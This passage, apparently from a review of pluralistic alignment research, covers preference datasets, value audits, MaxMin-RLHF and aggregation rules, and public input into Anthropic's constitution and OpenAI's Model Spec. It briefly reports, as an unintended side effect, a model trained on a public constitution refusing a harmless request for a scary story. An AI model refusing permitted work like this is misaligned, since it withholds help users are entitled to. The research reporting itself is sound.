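GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the trained models. Its mistakes matter less here because the experiment tested whether a model can learn an annotator's preferences, whatever they are, from a given set of candidate answers. But the experiment covers only two broad dimensions, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this limits the case for their remedy more than the case against the usual method. If models cannot learn even these large differences from standard data, they are unlikely to learn subtler ones. But the remedy's success on two dimensions does not show that the instruction also brings out subtler differences, such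 as a small community's way of addressing its elders.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the new method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries during 2025. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. For 44% of the comparisons, they also explained their choice in writing.

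The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can check whether someone who dissents on one prompt dissents in the same direction on others, which helps distinguish sincere disagreement from carelessness. Training on this data may also reward flattery less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared several datasets and found that annotators' tendency to choose answers that agree with the user was weakest in Community Alignment. The chosen answer agreed with the user more than the alternative did in 15.8% of pairs and less in 14.3%.

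Finding representative annotators was harder than finding representative survey participants. In India, 69% of the annotators were men, about 82% had a degree and only 4% were over 55. Older annotators in general had such trouble with the software that staff helped them by video call. Zhang and colleagues picked a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. All annotators needed some English because the instructions were in English.

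The prompts also limit the data, because the researchers told the model generating the shared prompts to avoid politics, human rights, emotional health and some other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects themselves, but a question like the bereaved daughter's would probably not be among those that ten or more people answered. The data are therefore better suited to studying disagreement about travel and hobbies than about the subjects people feel most strongly about.

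Meta also had an interest in the results, because its researchers criticised the standard method, proposed a replacement, tested it mostly on Meta's models and released a dataset built with it. However, they found that Llama's answers have the same slant as its competitors', and the data are public, so others can check the work. In an outside test, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment and compared its answers with national cultural profiles from a survey of managers. The training brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's. This is a hard test for Community Alignment, which records what individuals like rather than what is typical of their country, and Agarwal and colleagues were promoting their own dataset.

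To build their dataset, they had language models turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons between made-up answers designed to express contrasting values. In all five countries they tested, training a model on one country's comparisons brought it closer to that country's profile. But the five models resembled one another far more than the countries do, and kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. A simpler form of training, which imitates the preferred answers without using the rejected ones, kept 30%. Models need varied candidate answers to learn different values, but training can still reduce the differences between them.

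### Giving models a questionnaire

Researchers usually audit models' values by giving the models survey questions and comparing their answers with people's. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarises the early audits. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions disproportionately reflected those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. The same year, Durmus and colleagues found that models represented some populations poorly even when told to answer as people from a particular country. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on Inglehart and Welzel's map and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

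Nguyen and Ahmad repeated that study in 2026 with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused to answer some of the ten questions, such as whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. The other ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half of the map, but four of them were on the traditional rather than the secular side. Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in answers to everyday prompts, probably because models answer questionnaires differently from how they answer users. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Röttger and others showing that the values in models' survey answers often do not match those in their ordinary writing.

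The positions of individual models were unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question in 30 wordings, and repeated one wording ten times. They then calculated, for each model and question,

(variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models.

A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. Changing the instructions from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

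This criticism does not undermine the finding that models share a lean towards self-expression, because the ratio tests only whether the method can tell models apart. If every model gave nearly the same self-expressive answers, the denominator would be small and the ratio high, but the models as a group would still differ from most of humanity. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from this evidence that models tend towards self-expression, but not that one model is Swedish and another Canadian.

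Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already tested three assumptions behind such audits. These were that a model's cultural position stays stable when the questions are asked differently, that its answers on some issues predict its answers on others, and that prompts can make it consistently adopt a given culture's perspective. They concluded that these assumptions fail under systematic testing. Even so, researchers continue to use larger questionnaires. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) put 24 questions to models in 20 languages, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 to newer models such as GPT-5.4 to see whether naming a country moves their answers towards that country's.

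*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing a model's survey answers with a population's is the wrong way to assess cultural alignment, whatever the scores. Adding more questions does not answer this objection. The survey of 15,000 people gives it some support, because the dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey hardly separated them when people chose chatbot answers.

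### Whether a model should match the population

Even if better measurements confirmed the mismatch, it would not follow that models should mirror the people they serve. Survival values combine concern for economic security with distrust of outsiders, and a low score does not show which of these a model seldom expresses. A model that seldom mentions cost when giving advice neglects something poorer users need, but one that seldom encourages distrust of foreigners may be working as its developer intended, even where many people share that distrust.

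Agarwal and colleagues' method preserves whatever the survey respondents said, so the data include defenses of bribery and of the view that men have a stronger right to jobs than women. Training barely changed the models' average accuracy on gender equality, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change. The researchers ask whether matching respondents' views more closely would represent people faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias, and leave the question to others.

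It is also unclear which population a model should match. People differ widely within each country, so a model tuned to the Indian average would still suit many Indians badly. A model that guessed a user's values from her nationality would risk stereotyping her.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers need to be able to learn different preferences before they can decide what to do about them, a modest claim that the evidence supports. They do not recommend training models to satisfy every preference. A developer who collects traditional answers can still decide, for stated reasons, that a model should not defend some of them. When candidates are drawn independently, the developer never makes that decision, and an answer that mentions prayer drops out of the data along with one that defends bribery.

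## MaxMin-RLHF and its successors: training rules that protect smaller groups

A developer who has collected varied answers and recorded who chose which still has to combine those choices into one model. Standard training pools them, and the model's replies can then barely reflect the preferences of a group that makes up 30% of the annotators. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to prevent this, proposed training for the group that the model currently serves worst. Later proposals also aim to protect smaller groups, but they differ on how to find those groups and how much the majority should give up.

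### Training for the group served worst

The method needs data that link each comparison to the person who made it, but it does not need that person's age, religion or nationality.

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices. Suppose she made four choices, and one reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.20. If the other reward model's probabilities multiply to 0.03, she joins the first model's group.
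3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators in its group. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.
4. Measure the average score that the language model's answers get from each reward model. Train the language model a little to raise the lowest average, with the usual penalty for drift, then measure again.

The group served worst can change during step 4. If a model starts out pleasing the majority, it first learns to please the minority. Once the majority's average is lower than the minority's, training shifts back to pleasing the majority. If all goes well, the model settles on answers that both groups find tolerable.

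### The impossibility result and the experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues support the method with what they call an impossibility result. It compares the reward model trained on everyone's choices with one that fits a single group's choices. If the group has a share η of the population, the distance between the two is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where D limits the size of the text features behind the scores. With two groups, ε is the gap between how often each picks a given answer, from 0 if they choose alike to 1 if they always choose opposite answers. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore face the largest mismatch. A further step turns the mismatch into a loss, compared with a model trained for that group alone.

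"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem, which explains why pooling preferences is hardest on small groups. When two groups want opposite things, no single model, including one trained by maximin, can serve each group as well as a model of its own would. A different training rule can only change how the loss is divided between the groups.

In a small experiment, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy test because a review can be both positive and short.

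The larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated annotators from three pairs of groups with different tastes. After four rounds of sorting, every annotator was in the right group. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, averaged over the three pairs.

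| Training | Larger group's taste | Smaller group's taste |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |
| Pooled, groups of equal size | 55% | 53% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 56% | 48% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 55% | 48% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |

When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, pooled training left the minority worse off than no training. For one pair of groups, the pooled reward model predicted only 42% of the minority's choices, below the 50% expected by chance. MaxMin-RLHF avoided this without making the majority noticeably worse off.

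The size of the gain is less certain. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the two groups as equal in size when they explain how the method sorted annotators, so the fairest comparison is with pooled training on equal groups. That puts the minority's gain at about 4 points instead of 12. With 50 prompts per pair, a 4-point gain could be due to chance. The simulated annotators also share their group's taste exactly, whereas the real raters in Ali and colleagues' study disagreed a good deal within every group.

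### One question under six rules

Both groups could get what they wanted with the film reviews, but they cannot with the bereaved daughter's question. Suppose the developer must pick one reply for everyone and somehow knows how much each group would benefit from each reply, on a shared scale from 0 to 1.

| | Secular reply | Religious reply | Cautious reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (70%) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
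| Group B (30%) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Five of the rules below pick a single reply. The sixth varies the reply from one conversation to the next.

| Rule | Reply | Group A's benefit | Group B's benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Borda count | Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Maximal lottery | Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Maximin | Cautious | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
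| Nash welfare | Cautious | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Sampling by group size | Secular 70%, religious 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

The secular reply has the highest utilitarian welfare, which is the average benefit. It also gets 140 Borda points from every 100 people, against 100 for the cautious reply and 60 for the religious one. It beats each of the others by 70 to 30, so the maximal lottery selects it too. Maximin judges each reply by the benefit to its worst-off group, and it selects the cautious reply because the other two give that group nothing. Nash welfare multiplies people's benefits, so any reply that leaves someone with nothing scores zero.

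Utilitarian welfare would also choose the cautious reply, the compromise, if both groups valued it at 0.8. The Borda count and the maximal lottery would still choose the secular reply, because they use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength.

Sampling by group size works like random dictatorship in the Moral Machine example. It gives group B its proportional share but has the lowest average. If the model may vary its reply, maximizing Nash welfare means giving the secular reply 25% of the time and the cautious reply 75%. Group A then gets 0.7, as it does under sampling, but group B gets 0.45 instead of 0.3.

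### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery picks an answer at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat in pairwise comparisons. Let M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, minus the share who prefer z to y. If y is drawn from a maximal lottery and z from any other set of probabilities, the average of M(y, z) is at least zero.

The rule is most useful when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier 23-voter election, the religious reply beat the secular one by 1 vote, the secular reply beat the cautious one by 3, and the cautious reply beat the religious one by 7. In a three-way cycle, the rule gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The model would give the secular reply 7 times in 11, the religious reply 3 times and the cautious reply once.

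Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. Engineers first train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without scoring each answer separately. The language model then competes against versions of itself on the same prompts and learns to produce the preferred answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this approach approximates a maximal lottery.

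They recommend it because a majority's favourite always wins and adding an exact copy of an answer cannot change the result, although near-copies still can, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the worst case, it also loses as little average benefit as single comparisons allow.

None of this helps a minority when one answer beats every other head to head, because the maximal lottery then gives that answer every time, even if it wins by only 51 to 49. The rule can be harsher on a minority than the Borda count. In the earlier colour example, it always chooses blue, the majority's favourite, while the Borda count chose red, the compromise.

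### Why one comparison per person is not enough

Maximin and Nash welfare depend on how benefits are distributed across people. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison from each person cannot reveal that distribution, however many people take part.

Imagine two towns. In the first, half the people want religious replies, half want secular ones, and formality hardly matters to anyone. In the second, half want formal replies, half want informal ones, and religion hardly matters. A developer asks about two pairs of replies:

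- religious and formal, or secular and informal;
- religious and informal, or secular and formal.

Each pair splits each town 50–50. If every person judges only one pair, the towns look identical. But a reply that takes sides on religion would divide the first town and not the second, so a rule meant to protect the worst-off has to distinguish between them.

Asking each person about both pairs distinguishes the two towns. In the first town, anyone who picks the religious reply from one pair also picks it from the other, while in the second, anyone who does so picks the secular reply from the other pair, because people there choose by formality. Pooling the data anonymously loses this information because it no longer shows which answers came from the same person.

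Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in a population. Their theorem has demanding conditions:

- A person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of known features of the text.
- Everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody simply cares more than anyone else.
- The developer can generate a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features.
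- The number of people asked can grow without limit.

One comparison per person is also enough if people can say that they strongly prefer an answer. A third option, for people with no clear preference, may help for a different reason. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a split can come from lasting differences between people or from people who had no clear preference but had to pick an answer.

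Under the same conditions, one ordinary comparison per person does identify the answer with the highest average benefit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that learning average benefit from anonymous comparisons is impossible. These results are compatible because Ge and colleagues assume that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Without that assumption, some people may care far more than others, as in the example of students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant, and the same split in choices can result from very different average benefits.

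The practical lesson takes little work to follow, because datasets such as Community Alignment already contain many comparisons from each annotator. A developer mainly has to keep each person's choices together.

### Ensembles and personal models

MaxMin-RLHF requires the developer to decide how many groups there are. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method that avoids sorting people into groups. It fits a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, and gives each a weight. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher should match the share of annotators who prefer that answer. Halpern and colleagues call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated.

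For example, suppose 70% of annotators prefer secular replies to religious ones and 50% prefer short replies to long ones. Three reward models could match both figures, favoring short secular replies (with a weight of 0.5), long secular replies (0.2) and long religious replies (0.3). Four could also match them, favoring short secular replies (0.35), long secular replies (0.35), short religious replies (0.15) and long religious replies (0.15). Only the first ensemble implies that everyone who prefers religious replies also prefers long ones. Further comparisons would narrow the possibilities, but the reward models need not correspond to actual kinds of people.

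A developer can train a separate policy with each reward model. The developer could then show users several answers side by side, look for a statement that all the policies support, or pick a policy at random for each reply. With random selection, users still sometimes see minority answers, but in the three-reply example it has the same drawback as sampling by group size.

Developers can also choose a policy to suit each user. Full personalisation would give everyone in the three-reply example a benefit of 1, which no shared rule can match. Training a separate reward model for each user would take far more data than most people supply. Developers instead train a few basic reward models on everyone's choices, then use a handful of each user's own choices to estimate which mixture of those models fits them.

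Halpern and colleagues mention calls to limit personalisation because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. The risk is greater for some requests than others. A believer who receives religious comfort loses little by not seeing the secular version, but someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe is badly served by an answer tailored to her suspicions. One reasonable limit is to personalise tone and contested values but keep facts, and rules that protect other people, the same for everyone. The developer would still have to decide which values are contested.

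### Impact space: a floor under everyone's benefit

Personalisation doesn't help when one decision affects many people, such as the choice of who receives a donated kidney. For such cases, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a system by its impact, a short list of numbers recording the outcomes of its decisions.

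Suppose a system sends a food donation to one of two organisations. The first is 3 kilometres closer, and the second scores 1 point higher for need. Choosing the first over the second changes closeness and need by (3, −1). Carla gives a weight of 1 to each kilometre and 2 to each point of need, so the first is better for her by 3 − 2 = 1. David gives closeness the same weight but need a weight of 4, so the first is worse for him by 4 − 3 = 1.

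If the system chooses the first organisation 90% of the time, it does so 40 percentage points more often than a coin toss would. Its impact is 0.4 × (3, −1), or (1.2, −0.4). Multiplying by each person's weights gives Carla a benefit of 0.4 and David a loss of 0.4. A real system's impact is the average over all the decisions it is likely to face.

This description is useful because each person's benefit is a weighted sum of the impact, but depends on the system's internal parameters in a complicated way. A promise such as "nobody does worse than under coin tosses" therefore becomes a linear constraint. The developer looks for the impact that gives the highest average benefit while satisfying every constraint, then works back to the parameters that produce it.

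Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several floors. One guarantees that nobody is worse off than under coin tosses. Another limits each person's loss to a small fraction of the most she could have gained. Maximin is the special case in which the floor is set as high as possible for everyone. With a floor of 0.3 in the three-reply example, the model would give the secular reply half the time and the cautious reply half the time. Group A would get 0.8 and group B 0.3, for an average of 0.65. Compared with sampling by group size, group B does equally well and group A does better.

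Setting a floor also sets weights, because the best impact with a floor is the one a developer would get by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The developer chooses how much anyone may lose, and that limit determines the weights, whereas in the PRISM examples the developer chose the weights first and then discovered who lost.

The researchers tested the rules on people's choices about kidneys, food donations, Moral Machine dilemmas and chatbot answers. They estimated each person's weights from those choices and calculated how much each rule would benefit them, without retraining a chatbot. Among 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, maximising average benefit, standard RLHF and a version of random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses would. A floor on each person's benefit protected them, but average benefit fell further as the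 floor rose. A small number of people accounted for most of this drop.

These calculations assume that a fixed list of features (15 for the chatbot data) captures what people care about, and that the developer knows which decisions the system will face. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors gains power, but reply that standard training already distributes harm, less visibly, through the choice of annotators.

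### Tiny groups and harmful preferences

Maximin has a serious problem: it can make many people much worse off to protect a few, because it doesn't take group size into account. If group B were 1% of users instead of 30%, maximin would still select the cautious reply. Out of every 100 users, 99 would each lose 0.4 so that one could gain 0.6, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.6.

A defender can reply that even then the minority gets only a compromise, and that the rule would prioritize the majority if the majority became the worse-off group. This reply works when a decent compromise exists, but not when hardly any answer can please one of the groups. That group stays the worst-off, so training keeps making results worse for everyone else in exchange for tiny improvements for that group.

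Nash welfare is less extreme than maximin because it takes group sizes into account. Suppose the secular reply is worth 0.1 to group B instead of 0. Nash welfare then selects the cautious reply if group B is more than about 22% of the population, and the secular reply if it is smaller. Maximin selects the cautious reply whatever the group's size. A modest floor also limits how much others can lose for the sake of a tiny group. It seems the better choice for most purposes, although whoever sets the floor has to justify its level.

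If a few annotators enjoy only replies that demean other people, any decent model will serve them worst, so MaxMin-RLHF will train towards what they want. Nash welfare and floors reduce this problem but don't remove it, because both still treat the group's displeasure as a loss to repair. The remedy is to decide before training which preferences are too harmful to count, because no aggregation rule can make that decision.

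### Doubtful groups and benefits on different scales

The sorting procedure in MaxMin-RLHF always produces as many groups as the developer specifies. If a population contains groups of 60%, 30% and 10% and the developer specifies two, the smallest group will usually be merged into one of the others. The method then protects the merged group's average preferences, which may suit the smallest group badly. In the experiments, the specified number was correct because the simulation had exactly two groups.

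An inferred group should at least be stable to deserve protection, even if it isn't a community. A developer can check whether a separate reward model for each group predicts new choices better than a single model for everyone, and whether the same people end up together when the sorting starts from a different point.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the problem by setting floors for individuals, but individual estimates are noisier. Even if all 2,387 annotators benefited equally, chance would put the lowest estimate about three and a half standard errors below the average. A rule that protects the person with the lowest estimate may therefore protect someone whose benefit was measured inaccurately.

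Any rule that identifies the worst-off has to compare benefits between people, but comparisons of answers don't provide a common scale for doing so. For example, adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model could stop that group from ever counting as the worst served, even though the model's predictions would stay the same because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. The training rule that Chakraborty and colleagues published compares the groups' average scores directly, so its result can depend on an added constant that the data do not determine.

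Developers can set the starting point by measuring each group's gain over the original model or over coin tosses. They can also measure that gain as a fraction of the most the group could get. The choice of measure can change which group counts as worst-off. If one group has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.2 and another has gained 0.6 out of a possible 1, the first is worse off by the size of the gain, but the second is worse off by the fraction (60% against 75%). A developer who trains for the worst-off group therefore has to say which measure they used to identify it, and why.

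## Anthropic and OpenAI ask the public how their models should behave

The methods described so far infer people's values from their choices between particular outcomes or answers. A developer can also ask people about general rules, which anyone can read and object to. Anthropic and OpenAI both use written rules to shape their models, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. Each company has consulted about a thousand people. Anthropic asked them what the rules should be, while OpenAI asked them to rank answers to difficult prompts and compared their rankings with its rules.

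### Writing a constitution with 1,002 Americans

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model does part of the annotators' work. The model reads two answers to a prompt along with a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Engineers then use these choices in training much as they would use human ones. The people who write the principles therefore influence a very large number of judgments.

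In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried giving that job to members of the American public. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that tests forms of collective governance. The experiment had six steps.

1. Recruit participants. A survey company found 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region.
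2. Collect statements and votes. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants had to vote on 30 before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderate. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.
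4. Find opinion groups. Software placed people who voted alike close together on a map, then divided the map into clusters. It found two.
5. Select statements. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score explained below. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution.
6. Rewrite. They merged overlapping statements and turned each into an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". The result was a constitution of 75 principles.

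The sample was less representative than its demographics suggest. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because people without that background had submitted more junk in the pilot. Huang and colleagues defend this filter by noting that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it. People who pay no attention to AI may still have to live with its decisions. The survey company also could not balance the sample by race.

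### Group-aware consensus

The selection rule was designed to prevent a tyranny of the majority. For each statement, it takes the share of each opinion group that agrees and multiplies the shares together:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose group A has 80% of the participants and group B has 20%.

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
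|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted mainly by A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Moderately popular in both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Wanted mainly by B | 10% | 90% | 26% | 0.09 |
| Very popular in both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

A simple vote would rank the first statement, which 74% of people support, above the second. Group-aware consensus reverses that order, so group A cannot impose a rule that group B rejects. The score is a product, like Nash welfare, but it ignores the groups' sizes. A fifth of the participants therefore have as much power to block a statement as the other four-fifths.

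That power was considerable in practice. Stopping at 95 ideas set the cut-off at 0.723. Two equally supportive groups would reach that score only if about 85% of each agreed. Even when everyone in one group agreed, a statement failed if more than about 28% of the other group disagreed or passed.

However, being able to block a rule does not mean a group can get one adopted. The third statement in the table gets the same low score as the first. Suppose a devout group unanimously wants the AI to offer religious comfort to the bereaved, and a quarter of everyone else agrees. The score is 0.25, so the statement fails. The model must still answer the woman whose mother has died, and the principles that passed will shape its reply. Under one of them, the model should choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic", which probably favours the cautious or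 secular reply. Leaving a contested matter out of a constitution therefore does not keep the model neutral on it.

A minority can still get what it wants if other people support it. The public constitution has a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own constitution lacked. This principle could have passed even if few participants had a disability.

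The rule also protects only those minorities that the software detects. Suppose a small religious community makes up 3% of each of two opinion groups and rejects a statement that everyone else supports. The statement still scores 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, close to the highest in the study. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 if there are two groups but 0.44 if there are five, even though overall support is the same.

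Chance probably decided some of the close cases. Each statement received about 140 votes on average, or 70 from each group if the groups were the same size and voted equally often. A score near the cut-off would then have a margin of error of about 0.1. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so a different set of voters could have changed the result for many statements.

### Which statements divided people

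Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed because the groups disagreed: that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Other statements failed because few people in either group supported them. These included "AI should not give advice", "AI should have emotion" and a demand that developers not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

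The researchers had written both divisive statements as part of the initial 21. They labelled eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, and only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final constitution. The others that disappeared concern free speech, democracy, marginalised communities, historical injustice and respect for non-Western perspectives.

Anthropic's employees included four principles in the company's own constitution against giving offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public constitution has none, although participants had the chance to include them and it does ask for acceptance of people of different races and religions. The omission affects people who had no vote. The participants were a representative sample of Americans, so no selection rule could have corrected it.

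About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlap. The public's version emphasizes objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and its principles more often describe what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Most statements had broad support, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that public participation could "transcend partisan divides".

That conclusion is too optimistic, because many of the statements are hard to oppose. Two people can both want an AI to be "fair and impartial" and disagree completely about which answer on abortion is fair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Their method therefore finds agreement partly by asking about principles too general to reveal such disagreements.

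### What the public's principles changed

To measure the effect, the researchers trained two models, the Public model and the Standard model, that differed only in their constitutions. They used the same human judgments of helpfulness to train both, so the public's principles replaced only part of the training signal.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (accuracy) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
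| School mathematics (accuracy) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by people (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores, borrowed from chess, convert wins in head-to-head comparisons into points. The helpfulness difference is well within the margin of error. The harmlessness difference is just large enough to be statistically significant, although Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent in their summary. The difference is small in practice, since a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

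The clearest improvement was in social bias. The researchers measured it with questions that give too little information to answer, checking whether the model relies on stereotypes instead. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which may be due to the principle about disability. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they cannot tell how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

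The researchers also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys. Across the political spectrum, the Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the other model's were. Both models were closest to liberals. Huang and colleagues think the Public model scored lower because it more often declined to give an opinion, which fits its principles about impartiality. So a constitution written by the public can make a model resemble the public less. This is not necessarily a failure, because people may want a chatbot to share opinions less often than they do.

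Some principles had effects that participants probably did not intend. One favours the "least scary" response, and the Public model refused a user's request for a very scary story. Another favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously and got smarter with more data, while the Standard model correctly said that it does not learn from new experiences after training. Participants had voted on statements without seeing how a model would act on them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples in future.

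### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI began with the examples because the Model Spec, first published in 2024, was already long, and few people would read all of it before commenting. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision. OpenAI said it wanted much broader public input and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

OpenAI published the results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people could reasonably disagree. OpenAI had a model write answers from different points of view, which avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues found with four versions of the same answer.

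To find out which answers its own rules favoured, OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and asked it to rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with this Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People and the ranker disagreed mostly about what the model should be willing to say, especially political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

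The researchers tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they would bring the ranker closer to participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher was better at noticing subtle points. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want an AI model to pick up an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

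OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to change, weighing public preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. OpenAI says a proposal is less likely to succeed if it would apply higher in the Spec's hierarchy of rules. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on a site that sells access to AI models, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of individually targeted persuasion on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision until it had done more research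 and product work. OpenAI's own description of its review mentions the same concern about mass political persuasion.

### What 80% agreement does not show

An average agreement of 80% can include large differences between people. The ranker might agree with everyone 80% of the time, or with four-fifths of participants 90% of the time and the remaining fifth only 40% of the time. That fifth would have good reason to say that the Model Spec does not reflect its values. OpenAI broke the figure down by section of the Spec, which shows where people disagreed with the Spec but not who disagreed. It looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

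The figure also does not isolate the effect of the Model Spec. GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how it applied the Spec. It might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Spec. Comparing rankings made with and without it would show how much of the agreement comes from the Spec.

OpenAI chose prompts that it expected to divide people, so agreement on ordinary requests might be higher than 80%. But participants judged each answer on its own, without weighing what would happen if a model gave such answers to millions of users.

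OpenAI released the data, and five months later its researchers studied the reasons behind the rankings in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, participants had rated several criteria for a good answer from −10 (something to avoid) to +10 (something to do), and could also write their own. The cleaned data had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

An average of about 17 people judged each prompt. If a third of them were American, about 11 came from the other 18 countries, fewer than one per country. The data can therefore show that people disagree about a prompt, but not whether Kenyans, for example, judge it differently from Chileans.

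Hitzig and colleagues published two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four popular criteria per prompt that a single answer could satisfy. The researchers warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

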